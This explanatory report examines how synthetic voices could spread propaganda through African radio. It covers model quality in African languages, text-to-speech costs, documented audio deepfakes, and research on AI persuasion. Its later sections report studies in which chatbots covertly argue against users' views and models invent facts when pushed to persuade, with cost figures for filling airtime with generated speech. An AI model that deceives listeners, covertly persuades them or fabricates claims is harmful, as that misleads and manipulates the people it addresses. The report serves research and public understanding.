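Eight languages scored above 5, the level the researchers considered good enough for their purposes. The Twi results show that a readable sentence can still have the wrong meaning. A foreign propagandist who couldn't read Twi would not know which half of the script was wrong.

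The scores depend on very few reviewers, usually two or three per language and only one for Hausa. In a follow-up test, ten linguists rated Kanuri sentences, and three of them gave the highest marks to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lead reviewer then pointed out that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. The sheikh in Maiduguri recorded his message in both languages, so the mistake would matter there.

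All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably write better. Progress may be slow in the weakest languages, which have little text to learn from. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on 5,000 extra pairs of Kanuri and English sentences, its Kanuri got worse. Models also repeated sentences when generating text in bulk. Only 37% of 700,000 Chichewa sentences from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unique, though the next version reached 86% on a smaller batch.

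### Which languages have a voice?

ElevenLabs' most expressive model, v3, covers Afrikaans, Chichewa, Hausa, Lingala, Somali and Swahili, and more than a dozen South Asian languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. It does not cover Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu or Amharic. BeyondWords, which offers ElevenLabs voices to its own customers, had the same list in its *Supported languages* documentation in mid-2026.

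Google announced support for more than 70 languages in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, and its language list in *Gemini-TTS* includes Swahili, Punjabi, Sindhi, Sinhala and Urdu. The South African company Lelapa AI, in *Our Supported Languages*, lists several languages that ElevenLabs lacks, including Zulu, Xhosa, Yoruba and Igbo. Lelapa also offers transcription, so a listed language may not have a synthetic voice.

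Open models, which anyone can download and run, have caught up in the number of languages they cover. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated speech in 66 languages with 24 open systems, and Swahili was the only language from sub-Saharan Africa. *OmniVoice* (2026) introduced an open voice-cloning model for more than 600 languages. These include Wolof and Pulaar, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026).

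Supporting many languages is little evidence of quality. In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) prepared Bible recordings in 37 languages, 19 of them African and 13 South Asian, and compared five speech systems. In ten of the languages, three native speakers rated each clip from 1 to 5 for naturalness and clarity combined, without knowing which system had made it. The clips used sentences from the Bible, Wikipedia and everyday conversation.

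The table shows seven of those languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro is Google's commercial service, used here with a stock voice. The researchers trained EveryVoice, a small open system, from scratch on each language, using an average of about 94 hours of speech per language. OmniVoice cloned a speaker from one short clip per language.

| Language | Human recordings | Gemini, stock voice | EveryVoice, trained on the language | OmniVoice, clone |
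|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4.14 | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.71 |
| Hausa | 4.50 | 4.13 | 3.72 | 2.96 |
| Oromo | 3.58 | 2.50 | 4.18 | 3.49 |
| Shona | 4.26 | 2.92 | 3.13 | 2.75 |
| Yoruba | 3.94 | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| Hindi | 3.10 | 4.83 | 3.43 | 3.62 |
| Telugu | 4.26 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 4.59 |

In Swahili, Hindi and Telugu, listeners rated Gemini's speech above recordings of real people. The human clips were readings of the Bible and Wikipedia, so these scores don't show that Gemini would beat a good radio presenter. In Shona and Yoruba, every system scored about a point or more below the human recordings.

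The clone scored almost as high as the best stock voice in Swahili and Telugu, but more than a point lower in Hausa. The scores measure how good the speech sounded, not how closely it resembled the speaker's voice. That resemblance may matter more for a forged message from a known preacher.

Guzmán and colleagues also had software transcribe the synthetic speech and counted the words it got wrong. Gemini's error rate averaged 3.88% in the African languages it officially supported and 40.59% in the others. Google has since added languages, so the gap may now affect fewer of the African ones. EveryVoice's Yoruba had an error rate of 5.93%, slightly lower than the rate for human recordings, but listeners rated its sound only 2.93.

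EveryVoice also did worse on Wikipedia and conversational sentences than on the Bible, the only text it was trained on. If a radio station used such a voice, it would probably score lower reading news or gossip than reading scripture.

Other projects are adding to the supply of recordings. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) reports scores for generic voices in ten African languages, each from five native speakers. Swahili scored highest, at 4.12 out of 5. Kikuyu scored 3.87, Somali 3.76 and Wolof 3.65, while Maasai and Kipsigis scored below 3.5. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) released about 247 hours of studio recordings by 103 voice actors in 15 languages and varieties, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Luo. Google Research made the collection with African universities and companies.

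With good recordings, a small team can build a convincing generic voice. DeRenzi and colleagues adapted an existing open model using recordings of male voices reading the Bible, and two native speakers per language rated the generated speech. For clarity, Dholuo scored 4.71 out of 5, Hausa 4.50 and Chichewa 4.45. Naturalness scores were lower, at 4.59, 4.07 and 3.82 respectively.

### What a month of talk costs

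DeRenzi and colleagues generated more than 2,500 hours of speech in these three languages to train software that transcribes speech. They estimate that human recordings cost more than $100 to $150 an hour and that synthetic speech costs under 1% as much. At 1%, an hour would cost $1 to $1.50. Their figure for synthetic speech includes computing and fees for the language models that wrote the sentences, but not staff time or the cost of the original recordings. The comparison is with the cost of collecting speech data, which is a different job from presenting a radio show.

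Current prices give a similar figure. A station on air 18 hours a day for 30 days needs 540 hours of speech, or about 4.9 million words at 150 words a minute. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* listed Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS at $9 per million audio tokens. Google bills 25 tokens per second of audio, so 540 hours comes to 48.6 million tokens. Google charges for its other voices by the character, and the table assumes six characters per word, including the space.

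| Voice | Price | Cost of 540 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, to 31 December 2026 | $9 per million audio tokens | $437 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, from 1 January 2027 | $18 per million audio tokens | $875 |
| Chirp 3 HD, a stock voice | $30 per million characters, first million free | $845 |
| Instant custom voice, a clone | $60 per million characters | $1,750 |

Gemini also charges for the text it reads, which would add less than $8 a month at current prices even at three tokens per word. DeRenzi and colleagues discarded about 27% of the audio from one model because words were missing or extra. At that rate, a station would have to generate about 740 hours to get 540 usable ones, which would raise the cost from $437 to about $600. An open model has no hourly fee, but someone has to run it and pay for the computer.

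$437 a month works out to 81 cents for each hour on air, and the price from January is $1.62 an hour. A station that pays its presenters more than that for every hour of talk could save money by replacing them, as some stations already have. A station with volunteer presenters would save little. Synthetic speech doesn't reduce the cost of electricity for the transmitter or of a slot on someone else's station, so it helps most when an owner already has airtime to fill.

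Short messages cost almost nothing to synthesize. Ten new 90-second spots a day for a month, as many as the Burkina Faso campaign aired, would cost about $6 at Google's current price. A 30-second clip in a cloned voice would cost about 3 cents, so price would hardly deter anyone from forging a message.

### What is still weak

In tonal languages such as Yoruba, a change of pitch can turn one word into another. Guzmán and colleagues think tone and inconsistent spelling help explain why every system had higher error rates in African languages. Everyday writing often leaves out accents and other marks, so the software has to infer the pronunciation from context, as an English reader does with "read".

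Dialect causes similar problems. A single language on a price list can include dialects that sound quite different to local people, but the voice usually comes from a few speakers of one dialect. King notes that a system's regional accent can also shift mid-sentence, which speakers of the dialect would probably notice.

Many African speakers switch between languages as they talk, which Diack and colleagues list as a difficulty for speech software. Good separate scores for Hausa and English don't show how well a system handles a presenter who mixes the two. When GPT-4.5 wrote Kanuri, it often drifted into Hausa, a mixture readers would expect only where local people talk that way.

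Live conversation is harder still, because the software must also understand the caller. Diack and colleagues tested three speech recognition models on people describing pictures in 19 African languages. Even after extra training, the models got 42 to 51 of every 100 words wrong on average. One model transcribed a description of women standing as a description of women at a shop.

Those rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, since different spellings of the same word count as errors. Another AI model scored how well one system's transcripts kept the meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.74. That is enough to follow the gist of a call, but a host who misunderstood callers that often would soon sound odd.

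Producing a spoken reply quickly is less of a problem. Google made Gemini's speech available as a live stream in November 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes*, although the August 2025 language list for ElevenLabs' fast model included no sub-Saharan language. A station could fake a phone-in without a live conversation, because Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS can generate dialogue between several speakers, including the host and callers, from one script.

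That script would still need local knowledge. DeRenzi and colleagues cite research showing that language models did poorly at explaining Arabic proverbs and at writing culturally accurate stories in Indonesian and Sundanese. Someone would also have to supply local details, such as whose funeral was on Saturday or which bridge is out. A foreign operation would have to find those details, but a local politician's staff would already know them and could correct the language before the recording went out.

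## How has generated audio been used to deceive or persuade so far?

Most documented fake recordings imitate national politicians, and many appeared within days of an election. They spread mainly as voice notes and social media posts. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Voice imitated | Where it spread | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Atiku Abubakar and two allies, Nigeria | Twitter, WhatsApp | Fact-checkers, the same day |
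| June 2023 | Vladimir Putin, Russia | Hacked radio and television stations | Officials, the same day |
| 2023 | Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | TikTok | Journalists, after some weeks |
| January 2024 | Joe Biden, United States | Automated phone calls | State officials, the next day |
| December 2024 | Mahamudu Bawumia and John Mahama, Ghana | WhatsApp, TikTok, Facebook, YouTube, X | Fact-checkers, within days |
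| May 2025 | Peter Obi, Nigeria | YouTube | Fact-checkers |
| February 2026 | Rajeev Shukla, India | Pakistani television | Shukla himself |
| May 2026 | Bola Tinubu, Nigeria | TikTok, WhatsApp, Facebook, X | Fact-checkers, within days |

The figures on these cases count views, shares or calls, and none of them shows whether anybody changed a vote.

### Over the air

In the clearest radio case, stations in three Russian regions bordering Ukraine broadcast an address on 5 June 2023 in what sounded like Putin's voice. The voice was probably synthetic, according to The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023). The address said that Ukrainian forces had attacked, told residents of three regions to evacuate deeper into Russia, and declared a full mobilisation. DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) reports that the Kremlin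 blamed hackers, who also broke into television channels. There are no figures on how many people heard the address or acted on it.

The forgers took over the signal, so they did not have to fool an editor. DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, reports that hackers have since taken over the signals of American stations. They reconfigured badly secured audio equipment to carry their own sound, and listeners heard fake emergency tones and obscenities. These hackers are not known to have used a cloned voice, but the equipment would have carried one just as easily.

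In February 2026 the Pakistani channel ARY News played a fake audio clip of Rajeev Shukla, the vice-president of India's cricket board, talking about a World Cup match, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Audio Targets BCCI VP Rajeev Shukla on Pakistani TV* (2026). This source is an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, and the same database is wrong about who spread the Tinubu recording, so the details are less certain than those of the Russian case.

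The Pakistani case is closer to what Ohamadike fears for Africa, where community stations sometimes play listeners' WhatsApp clips without checking them. But he gives no example of a synthetic clip that was broadcast this way.

### Voice notes and social media

The day before Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, a recording appeared in which Atiku, an opposition candidate, seemed to plan to rig the vote with his running mate and a state governor. It probably contained little or no synthetic speech, though Ohamadike and others call it a deepfake. Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, found that someone had cut up old speeches and joined the pieces. The conversation made little sense, the background noise changed, and the voice saying "rig" belonged to none of the three men. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC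 to rig elections* also describes the recording as assembled from separate audio files.

Ndubuisi Ekekwe, a technology expert in Lagos, disagreed and said AI had cloned the voices, according to The Conclave's *Technology expert explains how Atiku, Okowa, and Tambuwal's voices were cloned*. The clip's odd pauses and uneven noise fit editing better than cloning. Thousands of people seem to have heard it, judging by view counts on Twitter. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, thinks the corrections did little to change the minds of people who already believed the clip, but that is an impression, not a survey result.

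Fake audio clips targeted both main candidates before Ghana's election of 7 December 2024. In one posted on 3 December, Bawumia, the vice-president, appeared to call Ghanaians "very gullible and weak-minded". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found it on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Dubawa's *Did Bawumia call Ghanaians gullible and promise to deceive them* reports that Ghanaian fact-checkers compared the clip with five of his speeches and noticed unnatural changes in pitch and an accent more polished than his own. In a WhatsApp recording, his opponent, Mahama, appeared to urge supporters to lie for votes. Dubawa's *Viral audio of John Mahama AI generated* identified it as fake in much the same way, with help from detection tools that the organisation's staff consider unreliable on their own.

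*Countering electoral disinformation* (Asante, 2025) describes Ghanaian recordings in which the candidates seemed to encourage violence and stir up ethnic conflicts and disputes over chieftaincy. On 3 December Mahama visited the Asantehene, the king of the Ashanti, to deny that a recording linking him to an attack on the king's convoy was genuine. He said that AI had imitated his voice and that a department in the president's office was behind it. The Onua Online (2024) report gives no evidence for either claim beyond his word. News coverage of a denial also tells people about the accusation, even if no station plays the clip.

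Mahama won the election, but this does not show that the clips hurt Bawumia, because forgers had attacked both men and nobody measured how many voters heard the clips.

In Sudan's best-documented case, a TikTok account posted what it called leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the ruler the army overthrew in 2019. The recordings appeared in 2023, during the civil war, and drew hundreds of thousands of views. That October, the BBC reported that they matched a Sudanese commentator's live broadcasts, including the pattern of speech and silence. Someone had evidently used voice conversion software to make the commentator sound like al-Bashir. There is little evidence of other cloned voices in the war, though Africa Defense Forum, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, reports that both sides used fake images to demonise each other.

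Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, has received by far the most AI-generated praise in these cases. In January 2023, videos made with Synthesia software showed a group of people urging citizens to support the junta, according to Global Voices (2023). ISS Africa's *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* reports hundreds of later clips, including invented endorsements by pop stars and Donald Trump. Other generated clips show Traoré addressing the Pope in fluent English.

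The people who make these clips may have little interest in Burkina Faso. Africa Defense Forum traces speeches to two France-based producers, Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant, and cites experts who think the motive is money from views. ISS Africa says the largest number of posts praising Traoré often comes from outside the country. English speeches also suit listeners in Ghana or Nigeria better than villagers in Burkina Faso, so the clips probably help his reputation abroad more than his hold on power at home.

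One such video appeared on YouTube on 30 May 2025. It lasted 49 minutes and seemed to show Peter Obi, a Nigerian opposition leader, reading a letter of support to Traoré. It had more than 136,000 views by late June, according to Emudianughe's *The rise of deepfakes and the fight for digital truth*. Dubawa found that the video's makers had laid new audio over a real media address about Nigerian affairs. Reviewers noticed that the lips did not quite match the words, a clue that anyone who only listened would miss.

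Forgers often combine generated speech with real footage. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from a network of investigative journalists, describes a clip in which a Pakistani candidate appears to call for a boycott of the February 2024 election. In the Philippines, a Facebook page used this method on 5 March 2026 to make Trump appear to praise President Marcos for his obedience. VERA Files debunked the clip 16 days later in *Trump did NOT say he ‘likes’ Marcos over Duterte* (2026).

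In *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, Benabid (2026) mentions deepfakes of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but writes that recycled images and rumours were enough to turn opinion against France after Niger's 2023 coup. According to research he cites, domestic politicians, rather than foreign states, play a central role in spreading false content in many African countries.

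### Before Nigeria's 2027 election

The false Tinubu recordings show how quickly a forgery can harm someone other than the person whose voice it imitates. On 26 May 2026 the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, posted a video of himself playing an old campaign clip of the president. Someone replaced the clip with three WhatsApp voice notes imitating Tinubu's voice. The speaker said he didn't want to end the country's insecurity, because it helped his party raise money. He also said he would make it worse in the south-east, the heartland of the Igbo, many of whom supported Obi in 2023.

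By 29 May, Bayo Onanuga, an adviser to Nigeria's President Tinubu, had publicly called for the prosecution of Otse, known as VDM, over a doctored recording. ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’* describes how fact-checkers found the original video and cleared Otse. One TikTok copy of the recording had only 211 likes and 25 shares by that date, according to Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026), so Onanuga's post probably told many more people about it.

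Dubawa also noticed that the speaker never paused for breath and left a sentence unfinished. The original video is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a listener's judgment. ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* reports that on 4 June the presidency announced the arrest of a suspect in Benin City. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026) still says that Otse circulated the audio.

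By late November, just over two months before the vote, a Dubawa editor was describing AI disinformation as "becoming commonplace" in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). Her example was parties using it to make their crowds look bigger. The electoral commission has announced a unit to detect deepfakes.

### Phone calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received recorded calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them their votes mattered in November, not in the primary. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning them and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary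 comfortably as a write-in candidate, but that result is little evidence of whether the calls kept some people at home.

In India's general election the same year, local politicians cloned their own voices for campaign calls that greeted voters by name. *Wired* reported more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. The politicians had approved the words, but voters who thought the call was personal were still mistaken about who was speaking.

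Fraudsters also imitate people live, as in 2023, when they used AI to pose as Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, in calls to European officials. Phone calls leave no public post for fact-checkers to find, so such cases come to light only if a recipient reports them.

### Why are there so few cases on air?

The Russian broadcast is the only case here in which an imitated voice deceived people over the radio, and no African station is known to have aired one. This may be because forgers don't need radio. A voice note costs nothing to send, and no producer can refuse it. PolitiFact notes that most news media did not report the Bawumia clip.

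The other explanation is that hardly anyone is monitoring radio. A coalition of Ghanaian fact-checkers ran two situation rooms from 4 to 11 December 2024, and almost 90% of the claims it dealt with came from social media, according to Asante. Social media may have carried most of the falsehoods, but it is also much easier to search than radio. If the 571 FM stations now on air in Ghana each broadcast for 18 hours a day, they produce more than 10,000 hours of sound daily in many languages, and two rooms could follow only a tiny part of that.

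Even where monitoring is weak, if a station played a forged speech by a president, the president's staff would soon hear of it and deny it, as the Kremlin did. Such large hoaxes are therefore probably rare. But a forged voice note from a district politician or a local preacher, played once on a small station, could easily go unrecorded, so the lack of known cases is almost no guide to how often this happens.

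### Real recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn that voices can be forged, politicians and other speakers can benefit from dismissing genuine recordings of themselves as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. During Ghana's 2024 campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, Bawumia's running mate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their confiscated excavators. The promise was embarrassing because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, and his campaign called the video doctored.

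Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) describe how journalists tried to settle the matter. The station GHOne asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and got different answers. Ghanaian newsrooms then sent the footage to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that runs a group of deepfake specialists. Four teams examined it and found no sign of AI manipulation. Their best evidence was that the words matched in every recording of the speech, which several people had filmed from different angles.

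A voice note or leaked phone call has no footage from a second angle to corroborate it, so it would be harder to defend against a claim that it is fake. After Nigeria's 2023 election, Obi said that a leaked recording of him asking a prominent bishop for support was fake. Dubawa lists the recording among the claims that fact-checkers debunked, but in the same article Chioma Iruke, a fact-checker who worked on it, recalls that it was hard to check without a suitable tool.

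A third of the cases that reached the WITNESS group in 2024 involved politicians who falsely blamed AI for genuine content. Journalists send the group their hardest cases, so the share among all disputed recordings may be quite different. The tactic has continued. The November 2026 report from Nigeria mentions a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then said the clips were manipulated.

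Ghanaian partisans also copied the "FAKE NEWS" stamp that newsrooms put on forged news graphics, and used it on true stories they disliked. GHOne responded by adding recordings of politicians' own words to its graphics, which helps only as long as the audience believes recordings.

### Presenters and politicians who use generated voices openly

Some stations have told listeners that the voices they were hearing were AI-generated. In April 2023 the Swiss station Couleur 3 had AI clones of its presenters host 13 hours of programming, and Fortune (2023) reports that it reminded listeners of this every 20 minutes. According to the station's head in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*, staff read everything before it aired because they were afraid of broadcasting false news. The same year, Live 95.5 in Portland, Oregon, introduced an AI version of its presenter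 Ashley Elzinga and told listeners from the start that it was AI.

The Sydney station CADA used an AI host called Thy on its weekday music show for six months before the public found out in April 2025, according to ARY News' *Australian Radio Network Faces Backlash Over AI-generated host* (2025). Graphic Online's *Radio station used AI DJ for months before being discovered* gives the station's own audience figure of about 72,000. The case shows that a station can keep a synthetic presenter on air for months without telling its audience. It is weaker evidence about talk shows or news bulletins, because many listeners probably came for the music and heard Thy only briefly between songs.

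Farm Radio International's *Radio and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for African broadcasters, says that stations in Africa and elsewhere can use AI to write news scripts and weather forecasts, and that broadcasters already use cloned voices to read scripts.

Politicians have used voice clones to deliver speeches they could not give in person. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally, with a caption explaining that AI had produced it from his notes. Anyone who only heard the speech would have missed the caption.

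Governments can also use voice clones to address people in languages their leaders do not know. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that New York's mayor, Eric Adams, had sent residents recorded calls about city events in Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he does not speak. The calls did not mention AI. Adams said people kept stopping him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

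## What does a synthetic voice add to propaganda that people can already broadcast?

Human presenters have broadcast propaganda for about a century, so a synthetic voice matters only if it can do something a hired presenter could not, or do the same job for much less money. It might convince listeners that someone they trust is speaking, or deliver more persuasive arguments than a human would. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but almost never with people who read little.

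### Can listeners tell a clone from a person?

In experiments run before 2025, listeners usually did better than guessing at telling synthetic voices from real ones, but they made many mistakes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of such studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

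Much of that work used older software and few speakers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden calls, and recruited 604 listeners online. About half the listeners, who weren't told that some of the voices were synthetic, heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. The others heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated.

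| What listeners heard | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | Same person? | 100% of answers were yes |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | Same person? | 83% yes |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | Same person? | 11% yes |
| A real voice | Real or AI? | 67% correct |
| A clone | Real or AI? | 61% correct |

The first three results are for the median listener and the last two are averages. The clones were slightly less convincing than the real person, but unsuspecting listeners usually accepted them.

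The people who were on guard mistook a real voice for AI about a third of the time. Suppose one voice note in 100 is a clone. A listener with this accuracy would wrongly reject about 32 of the 99 real notes and have a 61% chance of catching the clone, so about 98% of the notes they rejected would be real. Such suspicion helps a politician who wants to dismiss a real recording at least as much as it hurts a forger.

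Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared voice clones with generic synthetic voices, which imitate nobody. When 50 British listeners heard both kinds alongside real voices, they labelled 72% of the real voices as human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. The team made these recordings in 2024, and generic voices have probably improved since. A generic voice may not need to pass as human to be trusted, though. In a separate test, before anyone mentioned AI, listeners rated generic voices slightly more trustworthy than real ones, 58 to 54 out of 100.

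Lavan and colleagues used strangers' voices, whereas a preacher's followers know his voice well. That familiarity may not protect them from being fooled by a clone. "Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?" describes an experiment in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

Listeners also rely on poor clues. Many of Barrington and colleagues' participants listened for background noise, which made no measurable difference to their accuracy. The least accurate fifth relied on breathing as much as on inflection, while the most accurate paid more attention to pace. Breathing is sometimes a useful clue, since Dubawa's reviewers noticed missing breaths in the Tinubu recording. Longer and unscripted speech was easier to judge, which suggests that a clone is more likely to pass as real in a short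 clip than in a long interview.

Brief training may not help listeners much in detecting fake speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Some earlier experiments, however, found that training improved detection.

None of these results comes from an African language, and they could overstate or understate how easily synthetic voices fool radio listeners there. Native speakers are better at detecting clones in their own language, and synthetic Hausa and Shona are less convincing than synthetic English. But people in experiments are paid to listen closely, whereas people hearing a radio in a market are distracted by everything else going on. Ozogwu, Aimufua and colleagues argue in *The rising disinformation risk of audio deepfakes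 in Nigeria* that Nigerians often treat hearing a voice as an informal way of checking a claim. They review cases and earlier research but don't measure how often this habit misleads people.

### Do generated messages persuade?

Most experiments on AI persuasion have used typed conversations with chatbots. The best known are election studies by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

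*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

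A radio talk gives every listener the same words and can't reply, so a single written message is a closer comparison than a chat. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested both with British adults. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports smaller effects, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear advantage for interaction over one generic message. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that people changed their views after reading AI-written messages.

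Chatbots in these trials persuaded mainly by offering facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, telling a model to give information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it just to persuade, but the same methods made its claims less accurate. Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up. A radio listener with no other source of news would struggle to tell which claims were invented.

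AI models can now persuade better than experts in written conversation, but probably not in speech. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with champion debaters, who had researched the issues beforehand and could win cash bonuses. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, its lead over debaters who had also been coached fell to zero.

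At 150 words a minute, a person or a computer takes about two minutes to say a 294-word reply. Generated talk on the radio would therefore lose much of the advantage that these models have in text. A human presenter can also read an AI-written script, so a propagandist who wants better arguments doesn't need a synthetic voice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders.

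It may not matter much who delivers a factual argument. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model argued against the dubious beliefs of 955 people. It reduced those beliefs by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

That result probably doesn't extend to permissions, orders and threats. A claim that a vaccine causes sterility can persuade listeners no matter who makes it, but a promise that nobody will punish an attack on the neighbours is worthless unless it comes from someone with power. Likewise, a message forgiving former fighters needs to come from someone with religious authority, such as a cleric. A cloned voice adds most to messages like these, because their force depends mostly on who is speaking.

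### Trials that used speech

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, OpenAI tested how audio clips and spoken conversations changed the party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the AI clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by a human. A week later, almost no effect remained from the AI conversations (0.8%) or the AI clips (−0.72%). Voices have improved since, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

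*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial about feminism with 616 British adults. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The model argued to one group that feminism had not gone far enough and to another that it had gone too far, and it had no assigned side with the third. A fourth group recorded their own views without talking to the model, which helps separate its influence from the effect of thinking aloud. Opinions moved towards the side the model was assigned, and further when that side was pro-feminist. They also moved in a pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned side.

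The trial shows that a conversation can shift opinion even when the prompts tell the model to hold a position but don't tell it to persuade. It measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. A much smaller experiment, in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), also found that spoken AI arguments changed opinions more than a control conversation did. The 24 people who heard the arguments could read a transcript as they listened.

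None of these persuasion trials, in text or speech, was designed to study people who read little. Most of the text trials excluded them in practice because participants had to read and type, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials also screened participants on their writing.

Researchers have begun to fill part of this gap. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (registered in April 2026) describes a trial with about 3,000 university students in Benin, some of whom received an AI chatbot on WhatsApp around the presidential election. According to the registration, there was no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots from any low-income country. University students are among the best readers in Benin, so the results will reveal little about radio audiences. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler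 and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a registered trial in Tanzania of a voice assistant that gives business advice.

The closest evidence on people who read little comes from health programmes that use phone calls. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports on an Indian service that sends mothers automated calls with health information. An AI model chose which women should also get a call from a person to keep them from dropping out, but the AI did not speak to anyone itself. The women who benefited became more likely to take iron or calcium supplements. The trial suggests that calls can change what people do when they keep listening, though these calls came from a health programme that the women had reason to trust.

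### Is the limit supply or attention?

Ohamadike, an analyst at the research organisation Good Governance Africa, argues that almost nobody is defending radio. Monitors look for suspicious patterns in posts on public platforms, so they cannot detect a voice note played aloud in a minibus. Where stations air listeners' clips unchecked, a fake has to get past only one producer on a deadline before it reaches an audience that already trusts the station.

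He also warns of "synthetic consensus", in which many generated voices repeat one view until it sounds like the opinion of the community. A reader might notice that a set of posts look alike, but a listener is less likely to notice that a set of callers sound alike. Generating the voices costs much less than training journalists and maintaining detection tools in many languages.

The media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubt that cheaper production changes much. They argued in 2023 that false stories were already plentiful and cheap, and that their influence depends on how many people want them, pay attention to them and trust the source. On this view, many more hours of generated talk would change little because few people would listen.

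The best recent evidence for the sceptics is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 registered American voters used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

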